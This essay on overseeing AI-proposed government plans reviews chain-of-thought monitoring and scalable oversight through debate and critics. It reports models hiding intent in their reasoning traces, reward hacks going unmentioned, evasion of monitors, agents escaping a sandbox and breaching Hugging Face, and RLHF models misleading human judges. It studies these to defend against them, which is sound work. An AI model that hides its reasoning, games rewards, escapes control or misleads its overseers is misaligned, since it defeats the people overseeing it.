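*Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases each one catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced these evaluations, says that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

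But reading the trace can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop, so the result may be peculiar to this test. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

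Exame also mentions studies in which traces exposed problems that the actions alone did not. So an overseer should probably still want the trace, but she could first have a reviewer judge the plan and its evidence without the trace. If that reviewer objects to something and a colleague who has read the trace does not, the overseer should find out whether the trace supplied evidence or just a plausible excuse.

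### What happens when developers train on traces

In its 2025 work on detecting misbehaviour, OpenAI tried penalising models for bad intentions revealed in their traces. This sometimes helped in the short run, but it didn't eliminate the misbehaviour and could make a model hide its intent. The company advised developers not to penalise models for what they write in their traces, and to have a separate model clean up any traces that users would see.

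Google later measured a similar effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the traces fell by 61%. In a comparable run after the traces were hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

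Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start of training and 126 at the end, a rise of 26%. A monitor that relied on the traces would have detected 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so training would have seemed to reduce hacking by a tenth.

Developers have also trained on traces by accident. OpenAI found that automated graders could read traces during part of the training of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of training episodes. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed traces in 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

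OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores or on monitorability. Redwood, a safety research organisation, said that this removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had, but it still worried about effects too rare to show up in an average. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, that would be 15 episodes in every million. In a very large training run, this might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the aim, without changing the monitorability score. Redwood thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed something like this.

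Redwood thinks other influences may well matter more than these accidents. Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so they may learn to write uninformative traces. Training a model on its finished outputs can also change its traces, even if no grader reads the traces. This is a problem for the rule, which rewards an AI for proposals that an overseer likes. If she prefers rationales that sound public-spirited, the traces may start to sound public-spirited too, and may no longer contain the stray remark about dependence that she hoped to find.

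In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One of its guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's reasoning.

A government would need a similar separation. Investigators could read the traces and stop a plan, but if developers then trained the AI on the refusal, it would learn not to write whatever had alarmed the investigators. The officials who grade proposals for training would therefore have to work without the traces or the investigators' findings. As a result, they might reward a plan after investigators had found a bad motive behind it. Developers could drop such plans from the training data. This would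 put less pressure on the AI to hide its motives than penalising the plans would, but it would still favour models that write nothing alarming.

Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a prompt p, a trace c and an answer a is

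H(a | p) − H(a | p, c)

where H is the reader's remaining uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the AI will recommend a national service or a local one. Her uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace makes her 90% sure that it will recommend the national one, her uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the trace was worth 0.53.

The method improved monitorability in all three models with degraded traces that the researchers tested: one that had learned to compress its traces, one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and one that had trained on synthetic documents. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models with undamaged traces. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model isn't learning to fool one. But a trace that reveals what an AI will do may not reveal why. If an AI stated early in its trace that it would recommend a national service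 and gave a respectable reason, the trace would predict the recommendation very well, whether or not that reason produced it.

### Capable, accurate and readable

Some critics think the problem would remain even without mistakes in training. They argue that process-based supervision requires three things that no model can provide at once: better performance than people, a record of its thinking that shows what caused its answers, and a record that people can understand. A superhuman model could leave an accurate record that nobody can follow. If the record has to be both accurate and readable, the model is limited to thinking that people can follow. If a superhuman model's record is readable, it leaves out or misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

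In chess, for example, computers have worked out the perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left. Many of these moves are right because of how a vast number of continuations turn out, and no short explanation covers them all. A commentator can say that a move activates the rook, but this doesn't explain why the move wins.

Findings from 2026 fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing out a chain of thought, and how well they can control what a written one contains. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought, which draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also found. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text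 from other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Models' control over their reasoning traces increased quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented their lack of control as reassuring. Researchers had told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the trace. Most models complied less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning reduced compliance further, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When traces were of medium length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had reached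 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its traces, and that auditors need techniques beyond reading them. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but lower monitorability makes it harder to tell better behaviour from undetected misbehaviour.

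Part of the dispute over Astra concerns its architecture, which OpenAI changed so that the model can think for longer before it writes each token (Understanding AI, *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*). The sparser the written trace of its reasoning, the less an overseer can learn from it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written with Korbak the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that several critics were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

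The three goals may still be compatible for the work a government needs. At present the conflict is partly about money. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short trace. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. That extra cost matters much less to a ministry that wants one plan than to a company answering millions of questions. Inc. Russia adds that models with more control over their traces weren't always better at getting past monitors, so the trend may be less bad than it looks from the control scores.

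The argument is strongest for plans that depend on ideas nobody can put into words, as some chess moves do. But if, as Lazar argues, a government owes its citizens reasons they can assess, it should not adopt those plans anyway. It could settle for an AI of roughly human ability with accurate, readable reasoning traces, though it would miss some very good ideas.

The purpose of the record also matters. People often can't say how they came up with a mathematical proof, but others can check the proof line by line. If the case for a policy can be as complete as a proof, the overseer may not need to know how the AI thought of the policy.

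### When the real reason doesn't matter

Suppose a minister wants a new hospital in her constituency because it will win votes, and publishes a case for it based on waiting times and travel distances. Anyone can check the figures. If they are right and the region needs a hospital, it still needs one whatever her motive. In the same way, stated reasons that didn't produce an AI's plan can still justify it if the overseer can check every premise and the conclusion follows from them.

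The minister's motive matters when she says she considered six sites and chose the best one. The public can check her claims about that site, but has to trust her account of how she chose it. An overseer is in the same position whenever an argument relies on the AI's word, its choice among options, or its silence about side effects. The table applies this to the public assistant, with some invented details.

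| In the rationale | What the overseer can check | Does the AI's real reason matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of answers to pollsters' factual questions are wrong | The published polls | No |
| Half the country will have the assistant at year five, so errors among users must halve | The arithmetic and the rollout schedule | No |
| In four studies, people who read neutral summaries made fewer errors | The four studies, and whether a search finds others | Somewhat, because the AI chose the studies |
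| Errors will fall to 30% | The method, if other people can repeat it | Yes, if the figure is the AI's own judgement |
| A national service is the best of 12 designs | The designs that the AI submits | Yes, because the AI chose which to consider |
| Nothing about dependence | Only the harms that she or others think of | Yes |

The claims in the first two rows are sound whoever makes them, but they show only that there is a problem and how much the assistant would have to achieve. The case for adopting this particular plan comes almost entirely from the other rows.

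An AI can mislead through its choice of plan even when everything it writes is true. Suppose 20 designs would pass every check and five of them would make citizens dependent. An AI that wanted dependence could submit one of the five with an accurate rationale. If the overseer saw all 20 and drew one at random, she would have only a 25% chance of getting one of those five. Comparing the designs would be better than drawing at random, and either method would reduce the influence of the AI's motive. The AI would still have written the list, so she should also ask for designs from people or from another developer's AI. A rival AI could also argue against the plan, if she can judge between the two.

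To make omissions easier to detect, the overseer could require the AI to list the serious harms it considered and explain why it discounted each one. If dependence appears in the trace but not in the list, she has caught a false statement, not just an omission. This won't reveal a harm that influenced the AI's calculations without appearing in the trace, or one that the AI never considered.

An AI's motives also matter after its plan is approved. A designer's reasons for wanting a bridge make little difference once it is built, but the assistant would go on writing millions of summaries, and no rationale could settle in advance how it should describe every dispute. If the AI wanted people to depend on it, that aim could affect each of those choices, even if the original case for the service was sound. A checkable argument is therefore worth less when the plan leaves more discretion to the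 AI that proposed it.

### Evidence from inside the model

When a claim depends on the AI's honesty, it would help to have evidence the AI didn't write. Interpretability researchers look for such evidence in a model's internal calculations. One of their simpler tools is the activation probe, a small program that learns from examples to recognise a pattern in those calculations, such as one that accompanies deceptive answers.

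OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review whole transcripts. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed. An escape is also conspicuous, whereas an AI that leaves a side effect out of a report may appear to be writing an ordinary report.

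In the case of the assistant, researchers might look inside the AI for activity associated with readers' dependence while it was writing a rationale that never mentioned it. Such activity would suggest that the idea was present, but the AI might have considered it and rightly dismissed it. To learn whether the idea led to the recommendation, researchers would have to suppress the activity and see whether the AI recommended something else. This is the same test as changing the fee in the government's brief, but it might reveal influences that no official would have thought to vary.

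A ministry that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so it would need the developer's cooperation or an auditor with access. Developers would also have to keep the probes' findings out of training, because training on them might teach the model to avoid the pattern without giving up the aim. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until people can better understand and monitor them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), his example of a sufficient advance was a successor to the monitors that read traces.

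## Can overseers assess plans that are beyond their own ability?

An AI could state all its real reasons, and its overseer might still be unable to tell whether they are good. Approving a plan in advance relies on the hope that checking it takes less ability than devising it.

For some tasks, overseers can clearly check work that they would struggle to produce themselves. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, when the AI finds a law that permits the scheme, or a study that her staff had missed, the overseer of the public assistant can look it up.

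It is harder to check that a number has no such factors, since no single example proves it. Many of the claims an overseer cares about take the same form. Mathematicians have found quick tests for numbers, but nobody has found one for policies. An overseer needs to see only one serious hidden harm to confirm that the assistant has one, but to confirm that it has none, she would have to rule out every harm, including those she has never thought of.

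Even when a sound argument exists, it may be too long to write out. An AI can reach a conclusion by a short route that only another AI could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that putting the same reasoning into steps a person can judge may take more steps than the AI could produce.

### Knowing what the planner knows

The AI may also know facts that the overseer doesn't. Christiano calls the task of closing this gap informed oversight. The overseer has to know enough of what the AI knows to notice when a proposal is bad for a reason the AI knows about. Otherwise she is like someone who can see every bit of data leaving a computer but can't tell whether an attack is under way.

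An overseer who is cleverer or better informed than the AI in general may still misjudge its plan, because the AI can discover things in its search for a plan that she doesn't know. Suppose she knows far more about politics than the AI at first. The AI then searches through 100,000 versions of the plan and finds that the assistant spreads fastest if the government offers it first to people who have just moved house, because they haven't yet chosen a local newspaper. She may approve this as a kindness to new residents, without realising that local papers need newcomers to replace the readers they lose.

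Training widens the gap between an AI and its overseer because it repeatedly adjusts the AI until it has absorbed patterns from more data than anyone could read. The overseer can study the same data, but Christiano sees no guarantee that they would learn everything from it that the AI did.

Christiano hopes to give her an AI supervisor that shares the planner's knowledge. The planner and the supervisor could be two parts of one model, with the same information. Training would reward the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers about them. A critic asked him how such a supervisor could judge plans that run for years if it had been shown to work only on plans that run for days. Christiano replied that the planner would face the same difficulty, and that whatever allowed it to plan further ahead should also allow the supervisor to judge further ahead.

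That seems a good reply on skill. It is weaker on honesty, because training can reward accurate answers only where someone can tell which are accurate. It also doesn't help with facts about society that neither part of the model has.

### Splitting, criticism and debate

Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI. Three of them would suit a ministry.

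One way to assess a plan beyond the overseer's own ability is to split it into claims small enough for one person to check each in an afternoon, much as Ought proposes splitting long tasks. The overseer also has to check that the small claims together establish the plan's overall claim. In a training method called iterated amplification, developers combine answers to easier questions in this way and use the result to teach an AI to answer harder ones.

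Another approach is to add an AI critic. One AI proposes an answer, a second AI agrees or disagrees and explains why, and a person or a weaker AI judges.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, the second objects to a step that relies on a library of ready-made code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without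 understanding the rest of the program.

A debate about the public assistant could narrow in the same way. The AI says neutral summaries reduce factual errors, and its opponent says the main study doesn't support this. They end up disagreeing about whether the researchers tested readers on the same day or a month later, which an official can settle by reading the relevant page of the study.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a government that asks one AI for a plan and then questions it is using the structure of consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge asks questions. Debate researchers use consultancy as the baseline to compare debate against. In earlier experiments where the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate, and many people went wrong because the adviser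 had obscured the relevant evidence.

### How well do weaker judges do?

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the model alone or people working without it.

The early successes of debate came mostly from experiments, such as those by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, in which the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful passages. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full, the gains over consultancy were smaller.

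Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The strong model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the improvement an overseer needs if their main fear is approving a bad plan.

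In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critic, and summarised its disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can suggest this explanation but not establish it. An official might similarly receive a critic's report and stop reading the plan. A ministry could test for this by planting errors in old plans, then comparing how many the critic finds, how many the officials find alone, and how many they find together. It could use just one critique per plan, because a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

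The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the participants in each group to start with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

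Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started lower, so the nine-point gap between the groups at the end may be a better measure of the debate's effect than the sixteen-point gain. People who had read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

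Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled the judgements of several people and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy for human groups. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three AI judges, instructing some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When the judges were copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8%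 of the time. Requiring a consensus among copies of one model made their decisions worse. These results favour separate votes by people and by AIs from different developers over the consensus that government committees like.

Debate between AI advisers may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones, perhaps because stronger judges could learn more from watching the advisers attack each other's arguments.

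Oversight also depends on how far the AI's ability exceeds the overseer's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model tries to catch or resist another. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They estimated that an overseer 400 points below the AI in general ability would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar, 10% of the time in finding sabotage hidden in code, and 9.4% of the time in a war game about stopping an AI from escaping. The figure for judging debates was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

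These estimates already allow for building trust in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if five independent stages each work 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. The exact figures for the games deserve little weight, because the models were only acting as deceivers and the researchers extrapolated from models available in early 2025.

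Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI offered a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and a judge's verdict determined the reward. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also mention a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

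All these experiments used tasks with known answers or clear winners, because researchers need them to score the judges. The closest to a political test is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged disputed statements about COVID-19. Debate made them more accurate than a single adviser did, even when they held strong views beforehand, but each statement was either true or false. Nobody seems to have tested whether debate helps people choose between policies. Researchers could try it with past policies whose results are known, though the AIs would probably have learned those results in training.

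### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate works well when the AI that knows a plan is bad can point to the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this often fails. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. For example, a debater could say something vague and later claim to have meant something else. Their solution for AI debates was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement, so that its opponent could ask the copy what the statement meant.

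They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few errors. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the errors. For example, a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long has factors other than 1 and itself without revealing them. A dishonest debater can then claim that none of these factors is below a certain size and that none is above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Splitting the range again only produces more claims of the same kind.

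The physics debaters could construct such arguments in ordinary language. A dishonest debater chose a subclaim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true even if his main answer was wrong. He argued that the subclaim was true and supported his answer, then defended the subclaim in the same way, with another subclaim. After many rounds, he had either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

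The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also be long. Some honest arguments in the project reached about 30 claims before the debaters were even halfway through, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, it is 74% likely when each claim is 99% likely but only 29% likely when each is 96% likely, and few people can judge a claim that precisely from reading a paragraph about it.

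Random checks don't help much. If the case for the public assistant has 200 steps and one is fatally wrong, an overseer who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An AI critic might be confident from its knowledge of similar services that citizens would become dependent, but unable to identify the wrong step. The overseer would then have only one AI's judgment that the argument is probably sound and another's that it probably isn't. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to verify in this way.

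### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. An AI called the prover claims that a conclusion follows from a few subclaims, and a second AI, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it into smaller claims. The estimator gives probabilities for those, and the process repeats until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.

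At each level, the prover gains if the estimator's earlier number differs from what its new numbers imply and the prover correctly said whether the earlier number was too high or too low. At the bottom level, the person's judgement replaces the new numbers. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose an argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and both AIs know that one is false but not which. In the older kind of debate, the critic had to choose one to attack and would usually pick a true one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the conclusion fails because one of the ten is false. If the prover picks a subclaim that is true, the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains very little.

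Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. For an honest prover to win as well, two further assumptions must hold: the AI can correctly answer every subclaim its argument uses, and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

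If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then means at most a 4% chance that most studies don't actually support the drug. If a conclusion depends on a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, ρ is 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 20% chance that the conclusion is false.

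In training, an honest prover is also guaranteed very little reward for a fragile argument. The guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the AIs split the argument. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. The smaller this reward is, the more computing power the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much.

The method rejects correct but fragile arguments because it can't distinguish them from fragile arguments that are wrong. That is probably the right way to err with a plan for a whole country, although the country would sometimes lose a good plan. The method would also push the AI towards arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and such arguments are easier to explain to the public.

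An earlier version of the proof had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed by redefining stability. The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, but a government may face a plan like the public assistant only once. The assumption that the AI can answer every subclaim fails where the overseer most needs help, because no AI can predict whether ten years of summaries would weaken the habit of arguing about politics.

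### Fourteen attempts

Reviewers who rarely miss anything can still approve a bad plan if they see enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch a fatally flawed plan 95% of the time. The AI may revise and resubmit a rejected plan, and each revision removes the old flaw but introduces a new one. The chance that reviewers catch all of the first 14 versions is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 51%.

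| Versions the AI may submit | Chance that a flawed one passes if reviewers catch 95% | Chance if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Engels and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the chance of keeping control of AI through repeated risks, and calculate a half-life from it. Here the half-life is about 13.5 rounds.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers have the same 5% chance of missing the flaw each time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In practice they may become more suspicious after several rejections, which would lower the risk. They may also get tired, or the AI may learn from their objections what they tend to overlook. If their chance of missing the flaw rose by one percentage point each round, the overall risk would pass one half by the eighth version. A flaw that the reviewers always recognise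 would never get through, however often the AI resubmitted it.

Limiting the AI to three versions cuts the risk from 51% to 14%. However, a good plan may use up its three versions if reviewers wrongly reject it or ask for many small improvements. The limit also has to apply to the idea and not just to the document, or the AI could resubmit the assistant as a schools programme and then as a library service. The same reviewers should assess every version, because a new panel that hasn't read the earlier objections would judge the plan as if it were new.

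Requiring two panels to approve each version would reduce the risk over 14 versions further, to about 3%, if the panels made mistakes independently. Both would then miss the same flaw only 0.25% of the time. But panels that rely on the same AI critic will tend to miss the same things.

None of these limits applies to training, where an AI may submit many thousands of proposals and each approval reinforces whatever passes review. A ministry could tolerate a 5% error rate for a single decision, but in training the same rate would repeatedly reward flawed plans.

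### What an overseer can check about the public assistant

An overseer can check some claims in the assistant's rationale more fully than others before she decides. The table sorts some of these claims, using invented details.

| Claim | Who can check it in advance | How |
|---|---|---|
| The law allows the government to publish such summaries | The overseer today | Her lawyers read the law |
| Running costs match those of similar services | The overseer today | Officials ask suppliers for quotes |
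| The 400 steps of the rollout don't conflict | The overseer with AI help | AI critics look for conflicts, and officials confirm each one |
| The summaries treat all parties alike | The overseer with AI help | Critics search 100,000 trial summaries for bias, and a mixed panel judges those they flag |
| No published study contradicts the forecast | The overseer with AI help | Two AIs compete to find one, and officials read what they find |
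| Citizens will still argue about politics unaided in year ten | Nobody | |
| Enough newspapers will survive to offer an alternative | Nobody | |
| No later government will slant the summaries | Nobody | |

AI critics are much more reliable when they find a problem than when they find none. An official can confirm in a minute that a summary they flag is biased, but if they flag nothing, she can't tell whether they missed something. She can estimate how often the critics miss bias by planting a few biased summaries among the 100,000 and counting how many they catch, though she can plant only the kinds of bias that people have thought of.

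Better critics should gradually move claims from the middle group to the first, as AI tools become routine and officials learn how far to trust them. They won't move claims out of the last group, because the overseer would need information that doesn't exist yet to check them. A debate between two brilliant AIs about newspapers in 2036 would never reach a small claim that she could look up. The debate could still be worth holding, because it might bring up a danger she had missed, but she shouldn't treat the winner's forecast as something she has checked.

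She can still ask how the plan would turn out if the claims in the last group were false. If the government could stop the rollout after two years and leave the newspapers much as they were, she might approve the first two years without knowing what citizens will be like in year ten. If the plan is worth having only when all three claims are true, she has no sound basis for approving the full ten years, even if every other claim has passed every check.

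## Does seeking approval reward persuasion over truth?

When an overseer can't check a claim about the public assistant, her verdict depends partly on how convincing the claim sounds. A plan can therefore win approval because it is good or because the AI presents it well, so selecting for approval favours both good plans and persuasive presentation. This happens both when she picks one plan from many and when developers train the AI on her ratings. MONA doesn't prevent it, because MONA targets strategies that span several steps, and an AI can write a persuasive rationale in one.

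Training an AI on approval can make its plans more misleading without anyone intending to deceive. An AI might write its drafts almost at random, with some opening with a touching story about a pensioner and others leaving out a risk. If those drafts get higher ratings, training will make touching stories and missing risks more common, even if the AI has no view about what the overseer ought to believe.

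### A thousand drafts

Suppose the AI writes 1,000 versions of the plan for the assistant and submits the one the overseer will rate highest. Her rating of each version is its true quality plus its persuasiveness, meaning anything that raises the rating without improving the plan. Quality and persuasiveness are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of s.

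The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's average rating is 3.24 × √(1 + s²). Quality accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variation in ratings, and on average for the same share of the winner's rating. The winner's expected quality is therefore

3.24 / √(1 + s²)

If drafts don't differ in persuasiveness, the winner's average quality is 3.24. If s is 1, it falls to 2.29, which is what the overseer would get by choosing the best of about 55 drafts on quality alone. If s is 3, it falls to 1.02, about the same as choosing the best of four drafts on quality alone. The winner's average rating is then 10.25, and nine-tenths of that comes from persuasiveness.

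An overseer who knew all this could reduce the 10.25 to 1.02 and avoid expecting too much of the plan. But reducing every rating by the same proportion doesn't change which draft wins. To get a better plan, she has to judge quality more accurately or make the drafts differ less in persuasiveness. She can estimate the size of the problem by having several writers present the same plan to different officials. Much of the difference between the officials' ratings will come from the writing.

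Even when s is 3, the winner is better on average than a draft picked at random. That may not hold if extreme persuasiveness is more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose that nearly all drafts have a persuasiveness of 0, but that on average one in 1,000 contains an appeal that adds 20 to its rating. The standard deviation is then 0.63. With a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, the winner's expected quality would be 2.74. Here it is 1.37, because 63% of batches contain at least one of these drafts, which then wins almost regardless of its quality. If there are always rarer drafts with even stronger appeals, writing more drafts can eventually lower the winner's expected quality to the average.

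Quality and persuasiveness may also be related. If ρ is the correlation between them, the winner's expected quality is

3.24 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

| Spread of persuasiveness (s) | Correlation of −0.5 | No correlation | Correlation of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 2.29 | 2.81 |
| 3 | −0.61 | 1.02 | 2.25 |

In the bottom left of the table, choosing the highest-rated of 1,000 drafts is worse than picking one at random. This happens whenever the correlation is below −1/s. A negative correlation is plausible because a planner who looks hard for risks and reports them will tend to produce a better plan with a less attractive rationale. A positive correlation is also plausible if the overseer questions the AI closely, since sound plans should be easier to defend. Good questioning can therefore help even if it doesn't make the AI less eloquent.

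### Models trained to please

The experiment people most often cite for this effect is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a model on a prediction of how people would rate its answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the programs, they replaced human ratings with two simple tests, similar to those people write to check code. They gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

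After models were trained to win human approval, people approved of their outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more accurate. People accepted 65% of the wrong answers to questions about passages, up from 41%, and 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the tests written by the people checking them.

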